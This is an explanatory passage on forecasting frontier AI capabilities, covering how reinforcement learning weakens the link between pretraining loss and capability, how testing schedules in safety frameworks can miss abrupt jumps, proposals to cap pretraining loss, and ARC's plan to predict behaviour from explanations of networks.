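Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between pretraining loss and what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Du found that pretrained models with equal loss perform about equally well, but that finding can't be used to predict what later training will add.

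Single models can also depart from a trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored within about one point of that trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year.

### What safety frameworks assume about warning

Many developers have published safety frameworks that connect test results to decisions about training and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers also set out in the frameworks how and when they will test for these capabilities.

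Any such schedule assumes that a model won't go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. Suppose a developer tests every six months and sets its alarm at half the dangerous time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, at least one test will fall between the alarm level and the dangerous level, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the chance of that is only 60%. An ability that appears abruptly may develop too fast for any practical schedule to catch in time, unless the test measures a precursor instead.

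Anthropic's risk reports rely partly on watching for a general change of pace. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the company's February 2026 report draws heavily on evidence that isn't public, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the August report's scores on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, but an unreleased model scored 62.8%. Extending the line through the first two scores would not have predicted that rise. The August report covered events only up to a month before publication, and a month is more than a quarter of the current doubling time.

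In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for pretraining loss as a measure that developers can compare and use in shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, labs would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

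With a limit on how low a model's loss may go, nobody needs to predict which dangerous ability comes next, although someone still has to decide how low a loss is safe. Kaplan accepts that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic objects that a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that labs could use the wait to find better training methods. Either could produce a new ability without changing the measured loss.

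Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as one measure among several. They note that Pachocki also acknowledges that loss is weakly connected to tests that developers can act on. They add that labs could game the measure, since a model that never used the letter "Z" could be extremely capable and still have a high loss on ordinary text.

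Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. These figures would help outsiders notice a change of pace, but a lab would still need specific tests to learn whether its next model could, for example, help someone make a weapon.

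### Explaining a model instead of testing it

All these methods infer what a model will do from scores or trends. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to predict behavior from an explanation of how the model works. In the plan described in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), researchers would explain a network's behavior in training, use the explanations to predict how it will behave in new situations, and use those predictions to design a better loss.

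At present, nobody can do the first step for a large model. Christiano's example is the share of randomly generated math problems that GPT-5.6 solves, which people can measure by running the model but can't work out from its weights. ARC's approach relies on two conjectures, that good explanations exist and that finding them isn't much harder than finding the behavior was. Gradient descent found the behavior, so with the right setup it might also find the explanation. Christiano thinks the first conjecture is very likely true, gives the second less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

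Whether networks learn their structure piece by piece seems likely to matter if the search for an explanation runs alongside training, though Christiano doesn't discuss this. If a network learns one useful part at a time, the search would have to find an explanation for only one new part at each stage. If several parts are useful only together, a partial explanation might predict the model's behavior no better than no explanation, as when the model computes the parity of a string of bits.

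That wouldn't necessarily make ARC's plan fail. In the parity experiments, the weights moved toward the solution throughout the plateau, so a search that used the weights could have followed that movement while the outputs showed no improvement. ARC's second bet also concerns how hard a behavior is to explain relative to how hard it is to find, and large leaps make training harder too. A worse case for ARC would be a mechanism that gradient descent finds easily, in small steps, but whose parts make sense only once the whole is in place.
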